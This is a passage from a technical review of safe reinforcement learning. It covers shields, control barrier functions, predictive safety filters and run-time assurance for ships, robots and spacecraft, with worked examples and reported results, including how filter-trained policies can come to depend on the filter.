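For example, suppose the risk allowance q is 0.05 and an action leads to rough water with probability 0.1 and to calm water otherwise. The lowest achievable risk is 0.3 from rough water and 0 from calm water. The action's risk is therefore at least 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is within the allowance, so the shield permits it. If the probability of rough water were 0.2, the risk would be at least 0.06, which exceeds the allowance. The agent could then choose the action at most five times in six, and would have to choose an action with no risk the rest of the time.

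Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p, both in training and in use. With p = 0.01, a thousand training episodes could still include about ten violations. They also prove that, if some policy has a risk strictly below p, the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy could earn as the estimate of β improves.

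Both results assume a finite number of states and known probabilities for every safety-relevant change of state. In the example, if the designer entered 0.1 when the true probability was 0.2, the shield would permit a risk of at least 6 per cent, above the stated limit of 5 per cent.

The experiments used a data buffer, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man, with permitted risks from 0.1 to 5 per cent. PPO with the shield stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in all of the environments. In the two bridge-crossing tasks, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than PPO without a shield, because the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a detour.

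The smallest environment had 81 states. The largest, Pac-Man, had just over 100,000, even after the shield's model left out the coins, which affect only the reward. The coarse model of the vessel mentioned earlier has 64 million states, about 600 times as many as Pac-Man. Leaving out details therefore affects the size of a shield more than a faster solver does, but a designer has to be sure that no omitted detail affects safety, as the current did for the boat.

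### Looking ahead in a learned model

When nobody can write down the environment's behaviour, a neural network can learn to predict it. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) use such a network, called a world model, in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. At each step, their program simulates many n-step futures under the current policy and counts how many stay safe. If too few do, a backup policy trained separately to minimise cost takes over.

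Their theorem concerns the accuracy of this count. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe for n steps is within ε of the truth if the program simulates at least

(2/ε²) · log(2/δ)

futures, and if the KL divergence between the real and the learned probabilities of the next state is at most ε²/(2n²) in every state. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and n = 20, the program needs about 4,200 simulated futures per decision, and the divergence must stay below about 0.000003. If the next position followed a normal distribution whose spread the model had right, its predicted mean could be wrong by only 0.25 per cent of a standard deviation. It is hard to see how anyone could verify this for a neural network in every state. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and suggest that it may be enough for it to hold in the states that matter for safety.

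Even a perfect estimate would not guarantee safety, because the backup policy is itself trained and may fail. The look-ahead must also be long enough. A one-step look-ahead would let the boat accelerate, a mistake that a two-step look-ahead would catch.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on three Safety Gym tasks, with camera images as input. They compared it with a multiplier method that used the same kind of world model. The results here are for the simplest version of their method, which also penalises cost when training the policy.

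| Task | Violations with the shield | Violations with a multiplier | Reward with the shield | Reward with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354 | 24,996 | 17.3 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 29,720 | 52,157 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423 | 28,639 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield prevented between 43 and 63 per cent of the violations but lowered the reward. Thousands of violations remained over runs of 1 to 1.5 million frames. An approximate shield can reduce harm in a simulator, but it does not guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked, as a shield in the sense used by Alshiekh and colleagues is meant to do.

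### Shields that tighten their bounds in use

A shield can also come from a mathematical proof that covers a whole family of environments. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with the example of a train that must stop before a given point. An engineer writes the train's equations of motion and a rule for when it may accelerate, then uses software to help prove that the rule always leaves enough room to brake. The shield only has to evaluate a formula rather than list every state, so position and speed can be continuous.

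The formula may contain unknown quantities, such as the slope of the track or the true strength of the brakes. The shield starts with cautious bounds on these and tightens them as measurements arrive. If a train is travelling at 10 metres a second and its brakes are only known to achieve at least 1 metre per second squared, the shield must allow 50 metres for it to stop. If measurements establish that the brakes achieve at least 2, the shield need allow only 25 metres and can let the train brake later.

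The boat could benefit in the same way. A shield designed for a current of up to 1 cell a step would at first permit only braking. Once measurements showed the current was below a third of a cell a step, holding speed would be safe again.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a total failure probability ε, and every update based on noisy measurements uses up part of it. When none is left, such updates stop and the shield keeps its existing bounds. The part of the agent that decides how to combine measurements has no access to their values before it decides. Otherwise it could keep only the favourable readings, which would invalidate the statistics.

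Feng and colleagues prove that a run stays safe throughout with probability at least 1 − ε if the environment is "compatible" with the shield, meaning that the equations have the right form, the initial bounds are true and the measurement noise follows the stated distribution. The guarantee covers an unknown slope within the stated limits, but not a force missing from the equations.

Shields were tested on two train tasks, a robot that had to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft that had to avoid an intruder. Agents without a shield crashed between 94 and 987 times on average during training, and in the aircraft task they crashed 25 times in testing. Shielded agents never crashed. The simulations satisfied the shields' assumptions, so the results confirm that the method works under those assumptions but don't show that a real aircraft would satisfy them. Shielding added at most 15 per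 cent to training time.

The same experiments measured how much reward an agent loses when its shield is too cautious. In the aircraft task, an agent with a fixed shield, which could not update its bounds, earned a reward of 4.5, compared with 6.6 with an adaptive shield and 6.7 with no shield. The fixed shield had to treat every intruder as hostile, whereas the adaptive shield could allow a gentler manoeuvre once it established that an intruder was following the collision-avoidance system's rules. In the bridge task, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning to cross.

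### Collision regulations on the open sea

For ships, part of the safety rule already exists as law. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a shield from the international collision regulations, known as COLREGS. These say which of two vessels on a collision course must give way and which must keep its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff wrote the relevant rules in temporal logic. Their rule for crossing encounters has roughly this form:

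G( the crossing persists → F[0, r+m] a proper turn, and F[r, r+2m] no collision course ),

where r is the time needed to judge whether the encounter will persist, m is the time allowed for one part of a manoeuvre, and F means "at some point in this interval". Similar rules cover head-on encounters and overtaking. Another rule tells the vessel with right of way to hold its course, and a further one requires a last-minute manoeuvre if the other vessel fails to act. The emergency rule has the highest priority and the duty to hold course the lowest.

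A statechart, a diagram of modes and the conditions for switching between them, keeps track of which rule applies. Krasowski and Althoff prove that it follows the rules and their priorities. An action mask then restricts the policy according to the current mode:

- With no encounter, the policy may choose any action.
- With right of way, it must keep its course and speed.
- When it has to give way, it may choose only from manoeuvres that the program has checked. Each must include a turn large enough for the other crew to notice, to the right in head-on and crossing encounters. It must also end the collision course without the vessels' paths overlapping, on the assumption that the other vessel keeps its course and speed.
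- In an emergency, a separate controller takes over.

To detect an emergency, the program stops assuming that the other vessel behaves predictably. It computes every position that vessel could reach within its maximum speed and acceleration, and checks whether any of them overlaps the controlled vessel's path. If so, the emergency controller turns the controlled vessel by 90 degrees, accelerates it away or steers it behind the other vessel, depending on where the other vessel is.

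In tests on critical encounters, some invented and some from recorded traffic, the shielded agent always obeyed the formal rules and never collided, during training or afterwards. It also usually reached its destination. Agents without the shield often broke the rules and collided even after training, including those whose reward took the rules into account.

Krasowski and Althoff prove only one of the two perfect results, compliance with the rules, and only under their assumptions. They do not prove that collisions are impossible, because the regulations require a vessel in an emergency to minimise risk without defining what that means. The proof shows that the emergency controller takes over when it should, but the evidence that its manoeuvres work comes only from the tests.

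The assumptions also exclude much of ordinary navigation. They require exactly two vessels, both under power, on open water with no fixed obstacles, and the controlled vessel must have exact data on the other's position and speed. The equations of motion include no current, so an unexpected one would violate the same premise as in the boat example. The two-vessel limit comes from the regulations, which do not specify which duty comes first when a vessel must hold its course for one neighbour and turn for another. No shield can enforce both duties, so regulators would have to settle the conflict before anyone could prove compliance in busy waters.

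## Safety filters for ships and other moving vehicles

A shield works through a list of actions, but a ship's thrust and rudder vary continuously, so there is no list to work through. A safety filter instead corrects the action that the policy proposes. Given a proposal a_p in state s, it solves

minimise ‖a − a_p‖² subject to a being safe in s.

The filter leaves a safe proposed action unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe action. As with a shield, an action counts as safe only if the vehicle can still avoid a violation afterwards.

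### Limiting the closing speed

Let h be a vehicle's distance from a boundary it must not cross. The safe set contains every state with h ≥ 0. This set is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts inside it stays inside it from then on. A control barrier function achieves this by restricting how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closing speed is −dh/dt, so it may not exceed αh. With h = 10 metres and α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 5 metres a second. At 4 metres it is 2, and at the boundary it is zero.

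To see why this keeps the vehicle inside, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)·(dh/dt + αh), which the condition keeps at or above zero, so the product never falls. It follows that

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt),

and a vehicle that starts 10 metres away still has at least 3.7 metres after two seconds and 7 centimetres after ten. It can approach the boundary indefinitely without crossing it.

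Now suppose the filter can set a boat's velocity u directly, and let n be a vector of length 1 pointing away from the boundary, so that dh/dt = n·u. The filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to n·u ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times a second. If the policy proposes 8 metres a second towards the boundary and 3 along it, then at h = 10 the filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 5 but keeps the speed along it at 3, because moving along the boundary brings the vehicle no closer to it.

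If a current can carry the boat towards the boundary at up to 1 metre a second, the filter has to subtract that from its speed limit, which leaves 4 metres a second at 10 metres from the boundary. Without the subtraction, a policy that kept heading towards the boundary would end up 2 metres beyond it, where the rule makes the boat retreat at 1 metre a second, only enough to cancel the current. The filter also has to update often enough. If it updated only every three seconds, a boat 10 metres out and doing 5 metres a second could travel 15 metres between updates and cross the boundary.

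### A limit the brakes cannot meet

A real boat cannot instantly change to the speed the filter asks for. To follow the limit v = αh as it approaches the boundary, it has to decelerate at αv, or α²h. With α = 0.5, the speed limit 10 metres from the boundary is 5 metres per second, and the required deceleration is 2.5 metres per second squared. A boat that can decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 metres to stop from that speed, so it crosses the boundary even though it was within the speed limit until it had to brake.

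In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter with this flaw on a simulated object moving along a line. The object had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, could accelerate or brake at no more than 1, and earned most reward outside the permitted range. The filter did not account for the acceleration limit. Among episodes that started from a state where safety was possible, it kept 99.95 per cent safe with α = 0.5 and none safe with α = 3. The difference arises because the required deceleration at the centre, α²h, is 0.25 when α = 0.5, well within the object's limit, but 9 when α = 3.

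The remedy is to account for braking when defining the safe set. A boat that can decelerate at b can stop in time as long as v²/(2b) ≤ h, so at 10 metres with b = 1 it can safely travel at up to about 4.5 metres a second. In the same experiment, a policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with a correct barrier function stayed safe in every such episode and earned almost exactly the best possible return. But the calculation is easy only because the object moves in a straight line. A ship slides sideways as it turns and has weak reverse thrust, and nobody has a simple formula for the states from which it can still avoid all rocks and other vessels.

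### Checking the manoeuvre that follows

A predictive safety filter plans ahead instead of using the formula. At each step, it uses a model of the vehicle to search for action sequences that keep every predicted state safe and end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. It picks the sequence whose first action is closest to the one the policy proposed. The vehicle takes that action, and the filter plans again.

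The terminal set matters because a plan that only stayed clear of the rocks for 25 seconds could end a metre away from them at full speed. It also ensures that, if the model is exact, the filter always has a safe plan once it has found the first one. At each step, the filter can reuse the rest of the previous plan and add one action from the known controller.

A simpler design either keeps the policy's action or discards it. Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the vehicle took it and then handed over to a trusted backup controller. If the backup could still recover, the policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over. Engineers often call this kind of switch run-time assurance, though the term can also mean safety filtering in general.

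Suppose a boat is 10 metres from a boundary and approaching it at 3 metres a second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared, and it receives a new action every second. If the policy proposes full acceleration, then after one second the boat would be 6.5 metres from the boundary, moving at 4 metres a second, and would need 8 metres to stop. A switching filter therefore rejects the proposal and brakes fully. A filter that makes the smallest safe change would instead let the boat accelerate at about 0.65 metres per second squared. Switching is cruder, but it needs no optimisation while the vehicle is moving, and engineers can verify the backup controller without knowing anything about the neural network.

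| | Barrier function | Predictive filter | Switch to a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Predicts how an action changes h | Predicts the whole plan | Predicts the policy's action and the backup's recovery |
| Disturbance bound | Lowers the permitted closing speed | Adds a margin to every planned position | Adds a margin around the predicted recovery |
| Backup | None | A controller for the terminal set | A complete controller that can take over at any step |
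| Control authority | Some action must meet the limit in every safe state | The vehicle must be able to reach the terminal set in time | The backup must be able to reach its own safe region in time |

### A predictive filter on a model supply ship

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) combines a predictive filter with a PPO agent that steers a simulated Cybership II, a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. The agent follows a set path around obstacles by choosing a forward force and a turning moment. Its inputs are its position relative to the path and readings from a simulated laser scanner with 180 beams and a range of 150 metres. It earns reward for making progress close to the path and loses reward for being near obstacles, for collisions and for each correction by the filter.

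If F and T are the force and moment, scaled to their permitted ranges, and F_p and T_p are the agent's proposals, the filter solves

minimise (F − F_p)² + 0.01·(T − T_p)²

for the first of 50 steps of half a second each, subject to these conditions:

- The ship moves as its equations of motion predict.
- It stays at least 5 metres from every obstacle, and further away at the last step.
- Its velocities, force and moment stay within their limits.
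- Its final velocity is low enough for a known controller to keep it within that extra distance of its final position.

The filter penalises a change in force 100 times as heavily as the same scaled change in moment, so it tends to turn the ship rather than slow it. Turning suits this vessel because its maximum reverse force is only a tenth of its maximum forward force. The filter found a solution in less than 10 milliseconds on average.

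The program departs from the ideal filter in several ways. It treats the distance limits as soft constraints, which it can violate for a penalty, so it always returns an action, but not always a safe one. Vaaler and colleagues proved the terminal condition only for a linearised version of the ship's equations, and write that a further check should extend the proof to the full equations. The filter also assumes that other ships hold their course and speed for the next 25 seconds. It estimates wind and current forces from the ship's motion, but doesn't account for the worst case.

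The agents trained on randomly generated scenarios. In the simplest, with eight fixed obstacles, the agent without a filter crashed in about 40 per cent of episodes during the first 200,000 of a million steps, while the agent with the filter never crashed. When some of the obstacles were moving ships, a filter that used only the laser scanner could not prevent every collision, so Vaaler and colleagues had to give it the other ships' positions and velocities. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent without a filter, which had no data on those velocities.

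They then ran 100 test episodes in each type of scenario. Without the filter, the trained agent avoided collision in 98 per cent of episodes with fixed obstacles, 96 per cent with moving ships as well, and 95 per cent with currents and disturbing forces added. With the filter, it avoided collision and finished the course in every episode. The trained agent was already fairly safe, so the filter helped most early in training. However, 100 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

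The hardest tests used terrain from the Trondheim fjord and recorded ship traffic, neither of which appeared in training. On the fjord crossing, 17 per cent of episodes ended in collision without the filter and none did with it. The filtered agent collided once in 100 episodes at Agdenes, a narrow entrance with two-way traffic, and twice among the small islands of Sørbuøya, for a total of three collisions in 300 episodes. The agent without a filter did worse at both Agdenes and Sørbuøya.

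In the collision at Agdenes, another ship was crossing ahead at a safe distance when it turned to starboard, towards the agent, instead of carrying straight on as the filter had predicted. By then the ships were too close for the agent to get clear with the thrust it had. The filter's design may have contributed. Because it makes the smallest possible change to the agent's actions, it intervenes only at the last step when a collision can still be avoided, so an agent that relies on it can pass very close to obstacles. The recorded ships never gave way, which made the test harsher than real traffic, where the other crew would probably have reacted.

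A filter that allowed for every possible turn by the other ship, as Krasowski and Althoff's emergency check does, would have acted sooner but also closed off more water. In some episodes at Sørbuøya, the 5-metre margin already trapped the ship among the islands, although a passable route existed. On the fjord crossing, one episode ended with the agent stuck alongside another vessel and several hundred metres off its path. A larger margin would reduce collisions with ships that turn unexpectedly, but it would make these failures more common.

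### When the filter has to learn the vehicle

Vaaler and colleagues had measured parameters for their model ship. When a vehicle's parameters haven't been measured, the filter has to learn the dynamics from data or learn directly which actions are safe. Three methods published in 2026 do this, with very different kinds of assurance.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) presents a method that learns the system's dynamics and can switch from the learned policy to a backup policy. It models the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an error range, which is wider where data are scarce. The method predicts the states that would follow if the learned policy took its next action and the backup then took over, and surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain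 the true one. The learned policy keeps control only if all these regions are safe and the last lies inside a set of states that the backup never leaves.

The result is a probabilistic bound. If the chance of error at each step is at most 0.0001 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the chance of any error during the episode is at most 0.1, so the episode stays safe with probability at least 90 per cent. Across ten simulated tasks the bounds ranged from 90 to 99 per cent, and by the end of training the measured safety rate was 100 per cent in all of them. PPO-Lagrangian violated the constraint in nearly every episode of some tasks. But the bound holds only once the error ranges are accurate, and the filtered agent broke its constraints early in training, before they were. The bound also depends on the prediction errors being close to normally distributed.

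Goodall's largest assumption is that a backup is available, meaning a simple controller and a region in which it stays safe under every permitted disturbance. Providing one requires considerable knowledge of the vehicle, even though the method treats its dynamics as unknown. A hopping robot stayed perfectly safe and earned the full reward for staying upright, but its backup was so limited that the filter overrode the learned policy at every step.

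Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, worked on robot arms, but their filter has the same mathematical form as a barrier function. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero when the arm is exactly on its target path and positive otherwise, and requires

dV/dt + αV ≤ 0,

so that V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each second. A neural network learns V. If the torque τ changes dV/dt by b·τ, and e is the amount by which the policy's proposal breaks the condition, the filter subtracts (e/‖b‖²)·b from the proposal.

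Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that V then decays exponentially if two conditions hold. First, wherever b is zero, so that torque has no effect on V, the arm's own motion must already reduce V fast enough. Second, the filter must include a margin for the largest error in its learned model. Training measures only the average error, so they set that margin by experiment. With a margin of 0.5, the arm tracked its path worse than a classical adaptive controller did. A version with no margin gave the best results, but the proof for an imperfect model does not apply to it.

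That version reduced the tracking error of a two-jointed arm carrying 0.4 kg by 41 per cent with ordinary friction and by 24 per cent with five times the friction. In a separate test of different loads, the error with no load was 22.1 radians, compared with 0.50 for the classical controller, even though training had included an empty arm. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this to the division by ‖b‖². If e is 0.1 and b has length 1, the correction is 0.1 newton-metres, but if b has length 0.01, the correction is 10 newton-metres, equal to the most torque the policy may add. A filter can therefore destabilise the machine in states where it has the least control over V.

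Zhang and colleagues' method, FAITH, needs neither a model nor a ready-made backup. One network learns to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the controller behaves as safely as it can from then on. A second network, the filter, learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm below zero. Because the filter minimises a penalty instead of enforcing a strict limit, it still returns an action when none is safe.

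Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH in 4,096 episodes per task on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95 per cent of episodes with FAITH and 80.37 per cent without a filter, and FAITH kept 97 per cent of the reward. When the robot was pushed at the start of the episode, it stayed out in 85.45 per cent of episodes with FAITH and 21.53 per cent without a filter. A simple barrier filter with a well-chosen α matched FAITH's rate on the walking task, though with less reward, and reached 84.52 per cent on the push task.

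These are only measured rates, and Zhang and colleagues state that errors in learning leave the controller without a formal guarantee. The 99.95 per cent figure reflects two failures in 4,096 simulated episodes, and the trials on a real robot produced no safety statistics. FAITH also requires someone to choose the weight on predicted harm, a difficulty that constrained training was meant to remove. For the object that moves along a line, every episode stayed safe wherever safety was possible under the chosen weight. With half that weight, 99.99 per cent stayed safe, and with a quarter of it, almost none did.

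## What a policy learns when a filter corrects it

In the simplest training scenarios, the model ship of Vaaler and colleagues never crashed while its filter was on. This result shows that the policy and filter were safe together, but it does not establish that the policy is safe alone, because a policy can earn full reward by proposing dangerous actions that the filter always corrects. The policy's own safety matters if the filter fails, if someone switches it off, or if the designer wants to leave it out to save computing time or communication.

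### Many proposals, one outcome

Suppose a barrier filter lets a boat approach a boundary at no more than 5 metres a second from 10 metres away. If the policy proposes 6, 8 or 20 metres a second, the filter reduces each to 5, so the boat moves the same way and earns the same reward each time. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that a perfect critic, the network that predicts future reward, would give all three proposals the same value. Training normally follows the slope of that value to a better action, but above 5 metres a second the slope is zero. Training therefore doesn't teach a policy that proposes 20 to propose less, although without the filter the boat would cross the boundary in half a second.

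In practice, a critic's estimates are uneven rather than flat. Markgraf and colleagues point out that the unevenness can help by accident, but can also lead the policy towards whichever unsafe proposal the critic overrates.

Building the filter into the policy as a final layer doesn't solve the problem. The training algorithm can then calculate how a change in the proposal affects the executed action, but changing the proposal from 8 to 9 has no effect, so the slope is again zero. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm in this arrangement than when the filter was treated as part of the environment.

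The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty such as w·‖a_p − a‖² from the reward, where a_p is the proposed action, a is the executed one, and w is a weight the designer has to choose. The three proposals then lose w, 9w and 225w, which pushes the policy towards proposing 5. In principle, the penalty need not change the best behaviour, since a policy that proposes exactly 5 loses nothing. But most policies add random variation to their actions during training, so they have to aim below 5 to avoid frequent corrections.

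Filtered training also leaves a gap in the data. A working filter never lets the boat get within 2 metres of the boundary at 5 metres a second, so the policy gets no training in recovering from that state. Once the filter is off, a single uncorrected proposal can put the boat there.

### Earlier evidence from pendulums and spacecraft

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured how often policies come to depend on a filter. They trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The others, in two and three dimensions, were to bring one spacecraft within 20 metres of another, starting at least 100 metres away and arriving at less than 0.2 metres a second. The approaching spacecraft also had to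 obey a speed limit that fell as it got closer, from about 0.41 metres a second at 100 metres.

Some of the filters switched to a backup controller, and others made the smallest safe change to the policy's action. Both kinds identified safe states either from a formula or by simulating the backup controller, but the pendulum had only a switching filter that used simulation. The algorithms were PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied.

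The table gives average results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with a formula-based switching filter. The last column gives results from tests without the filter.

| Training method | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Steps that broke a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
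| Filter, penalty for corrections | 88% | 89% | 1 of 703 |
| Filter, executed actions recorded as the policy's own | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents trained with a filter and no penalty docked almost as well when the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps, compared with half for agents trained with neither filter nor penalty. The filter had kept them within the limits during training, but they had not learned to do so themselves. Adding a penalty of 0.001 for each corrected step almost eliminated the violations. Over the longest episodes, of 1,000 steps, these penalties could add up to as much as the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues did not test other penalty sizes.

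The penalty was less reliable with a filter that simulated its backup. On the same task, removing that filter cut the docking rate from 92 to 34 per cent for agents trained without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 per cent for those trained with one. But in three dimensions, the penalised agents docked about equally often with and without the filter. Results also varied among agents that differed only in their random starting values. A designer therefore can't tell from the training method whether a policy depends on its filter, and has to test that policy with the filter off.

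Recording executed actions as the policy's own worked badly with PPO, whose agents then lasted only 65 of 200 steps on the pendulum without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration near the limits. Another likely cause is that PPO's update assumes the policy chose the recorded actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that simple corrections can keep policy gradients unbiased when a filter changes the actions. As Markgraf and colleagues describe the result, the update should use the outcome of the executed action but adjust the probability of the proposed one. SAC doesn't rely on the same assumption, and when trained with executed actions it balanced the pendulum for all 200 steps even without the filter. It hardly ever docked the spacecraft under any training method, so the docking results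 reveal little about SAC.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising violations. If exploration has to be safe, they recommend training with a filter and penalising its corrections. Anyone who trains entirely in simulation can use the first option.

### Teaching the policy what the filter would do

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) removes the filter to reduce computation and communication. Its simulated robots cross a 10-metre square arena from opposite sides, avoiding round obstacles and one another. During training, a central barrier filter corrects the whole team's actions at once, so it needs every robot's state and proposed action. With 20 robots, it must keep 190 pairs apart, and each solution takes 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between control updates. Without the filter, the policy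 takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

No collisions occurred while the team's SAC policy trained behind the filter. When the policy was tested without the filter, 98.3 per cent of episodes had a collision. Every robot still reached its goal, so measuring task success alone would again have missed the collisions.

The remedy has two parts. The first replaces SAC with implicit Q-learning, in which the critic evaluates only executed actions and does not search untested proposals for the highest predicted value. The policy learns to copy the executed actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than usual and those that the filter corrected.

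The second part, filter distillation, fills the gap in the data. At every update, the program draws 256 states. About 40 per cent are invented situations in which robots are within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it. The rest are recorded states, half of them randomly altered. A simple controller proposes an action towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. The robots never have to take a dangerous action to produce these examples.

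Gadipudi and colleagues tested the parts separately, using robots that control their acceleration and sense only what is within 3 metres. Training used three robots and four obstacles. The second test used 16 robots and two obstacles, without retraining.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 100% |
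| SAC with distillation | 0% | 13.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0% | 7.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 2.0% |

Learning from executed actions removed most collisions in the familiar setting but none in the crowded one. Distillation made a larger difference, and used alone it led to the fewest collisions. However, distillation alone only trains the policy to imitate the filtered controller, with no reward for improving on that controller. In the crowded test, 92.6 per cent of robots trained this way reached their goals, compared with 99.6 per cent for the full method.

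### From imitation error to collision risk

The proof starts with the policy's imitation error. For robots that set their velocity directly, let ν be the speed by which the policy exceeds the filter's limit on approaching an obstacle. If the policy's action differs from the filter's by e, then ν is at most e. The distance h to the edge of the safety margin then satisfies

h_{t+1} ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h_t − Δt·ν_t,

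where α is the barrier constant and Δt the time between updates. With their values, α = 3 per second and Δt = 0.05 seconds, the effect of an earlier error shrinks by 15 per cent at each step, so errors can't build up indefinitely. If ν never exceeds 0.15 metres a second, a robot that starts outside the margin goes at most 0.15/3 = 0.05 metres into it. The margin is 0.075 metres wide, so there is no collision.

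Training measures an average error, however, while this argument needs a maximum. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of hitting a given obstacle at a given step by

C·E[ν²] / (αρ)²,

where ρ is the width of the margin and E averages over the states used for distillation. C expresses their coverage assumption: the robots may visit any group of states at most C times as often as distillation samples it. If they reach situations that distillation never samples, no finite C exists and the bound doesn't apply.

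The bound is also loose. With C = 1 and a typical ν of 0.05 metres a second, close to what they measured with five robots, it gives a risk of about 5 per cent per step (0.05²/0.225²). The summed risk exceeds 100 per cent after 21 steps, or about one second, so the bound is too weak to certify a whole crossing at that error. The inequalities held in all 75 trained policies they checked, and lower imitation error generally went with fewer collisions.

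Robots that control their acceleration need a further allowance for the time between updates. In a deliberately difficult approach, this effect used up 0.08 to 0.10 metres of a 0.10-metre margin. Gadipudi and colleagues rely instead on measured safety for these robots, including the one in the 98 per cent result.

### Where collisions remained

With local sensing, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes, 300 in each of six settings with one or three robots. The true collision rate in any one setting could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

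With three robots and four obstacles, policies that observed the whole arena did worse, colliding in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer because robots using it wait, while robots that observe the whole arena cut through narrow gaps. But the two kinds of policy also used different networks. The network designed for local sensing still had no collisions in the same setting when its range was unlimited, so the design of the network may matter more than the sensing range.

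Collisions also returned as scenes became more crowded. In one test with eight obstacles, three robots with full observation collided in 98 per cent of episodes. Policies with local sensing that were trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but in random layouts with 20 robots they collided in 3.3 per cent of episodes.

Safety carried over better to larger teams when distillation had a higher weight. With 16 robots, the collision rate fell from 36 per cent at a weight of 10 to 18.3 per cent at 25, 7 per cent at 50 and 1.3 per cent at 100. All four policies had a perfect record with three robots, so tests in the training setting could not have distinguished the safest from the most dangerous.

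The team also flew three or five small quadrotors without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening and the policy steered them together until they touched. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the policy was at fault. Conditions were easier than in an operational flight because all the drones flew at one height and a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

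Penalties can also produce a policy that works without its filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) combines filtered training with a reward based on the barrier condition, and reports that a humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues adapted the method to three acceleration-controlled robots with local sensing and four obstacles, 44 per cent of episodes had a collision. However, that version reached few goals even with the filter on, so the collisions may reflect a poor adaptation rather than a weakness of penalties.

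### When the filter stays

Some designers intend the policy to rely on its filter. Zhang and colleagues put no safety term in the task reward of FAITH, so that the task policy can maximise its return and adapt to the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which studies competing robots, says it is essential to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns to avoid manoeuvres that the filter would interrupt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it, but that a policy trained without one may never learn to be safe by itself.

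*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) shows that a permanent filter can allow a policy to choose both a control input and how long to wait before the next one. Fewer updates mean less communication. If a prediction shows the machine tilting too far, the filter substitutes a standard backup controller and the shortest waiting time. Each correction also carries a penalty.

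| Simulated machine | Average wait with filter and penalty | Average wait with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Cart with a pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The comparison appears to use separately trained policies, so it shows the benefit of training and operating with the filter, not the effect of switching the filter off after training. It also removes the filter and the penalty together, so their effects cannot be separated. Replacing the filter with a Lagrange multiplier gave waits 21 to 52 per cent shorter than the filtered policy's, and on the quadrotor 35 per cent of steps exceeded the tilt threshold.

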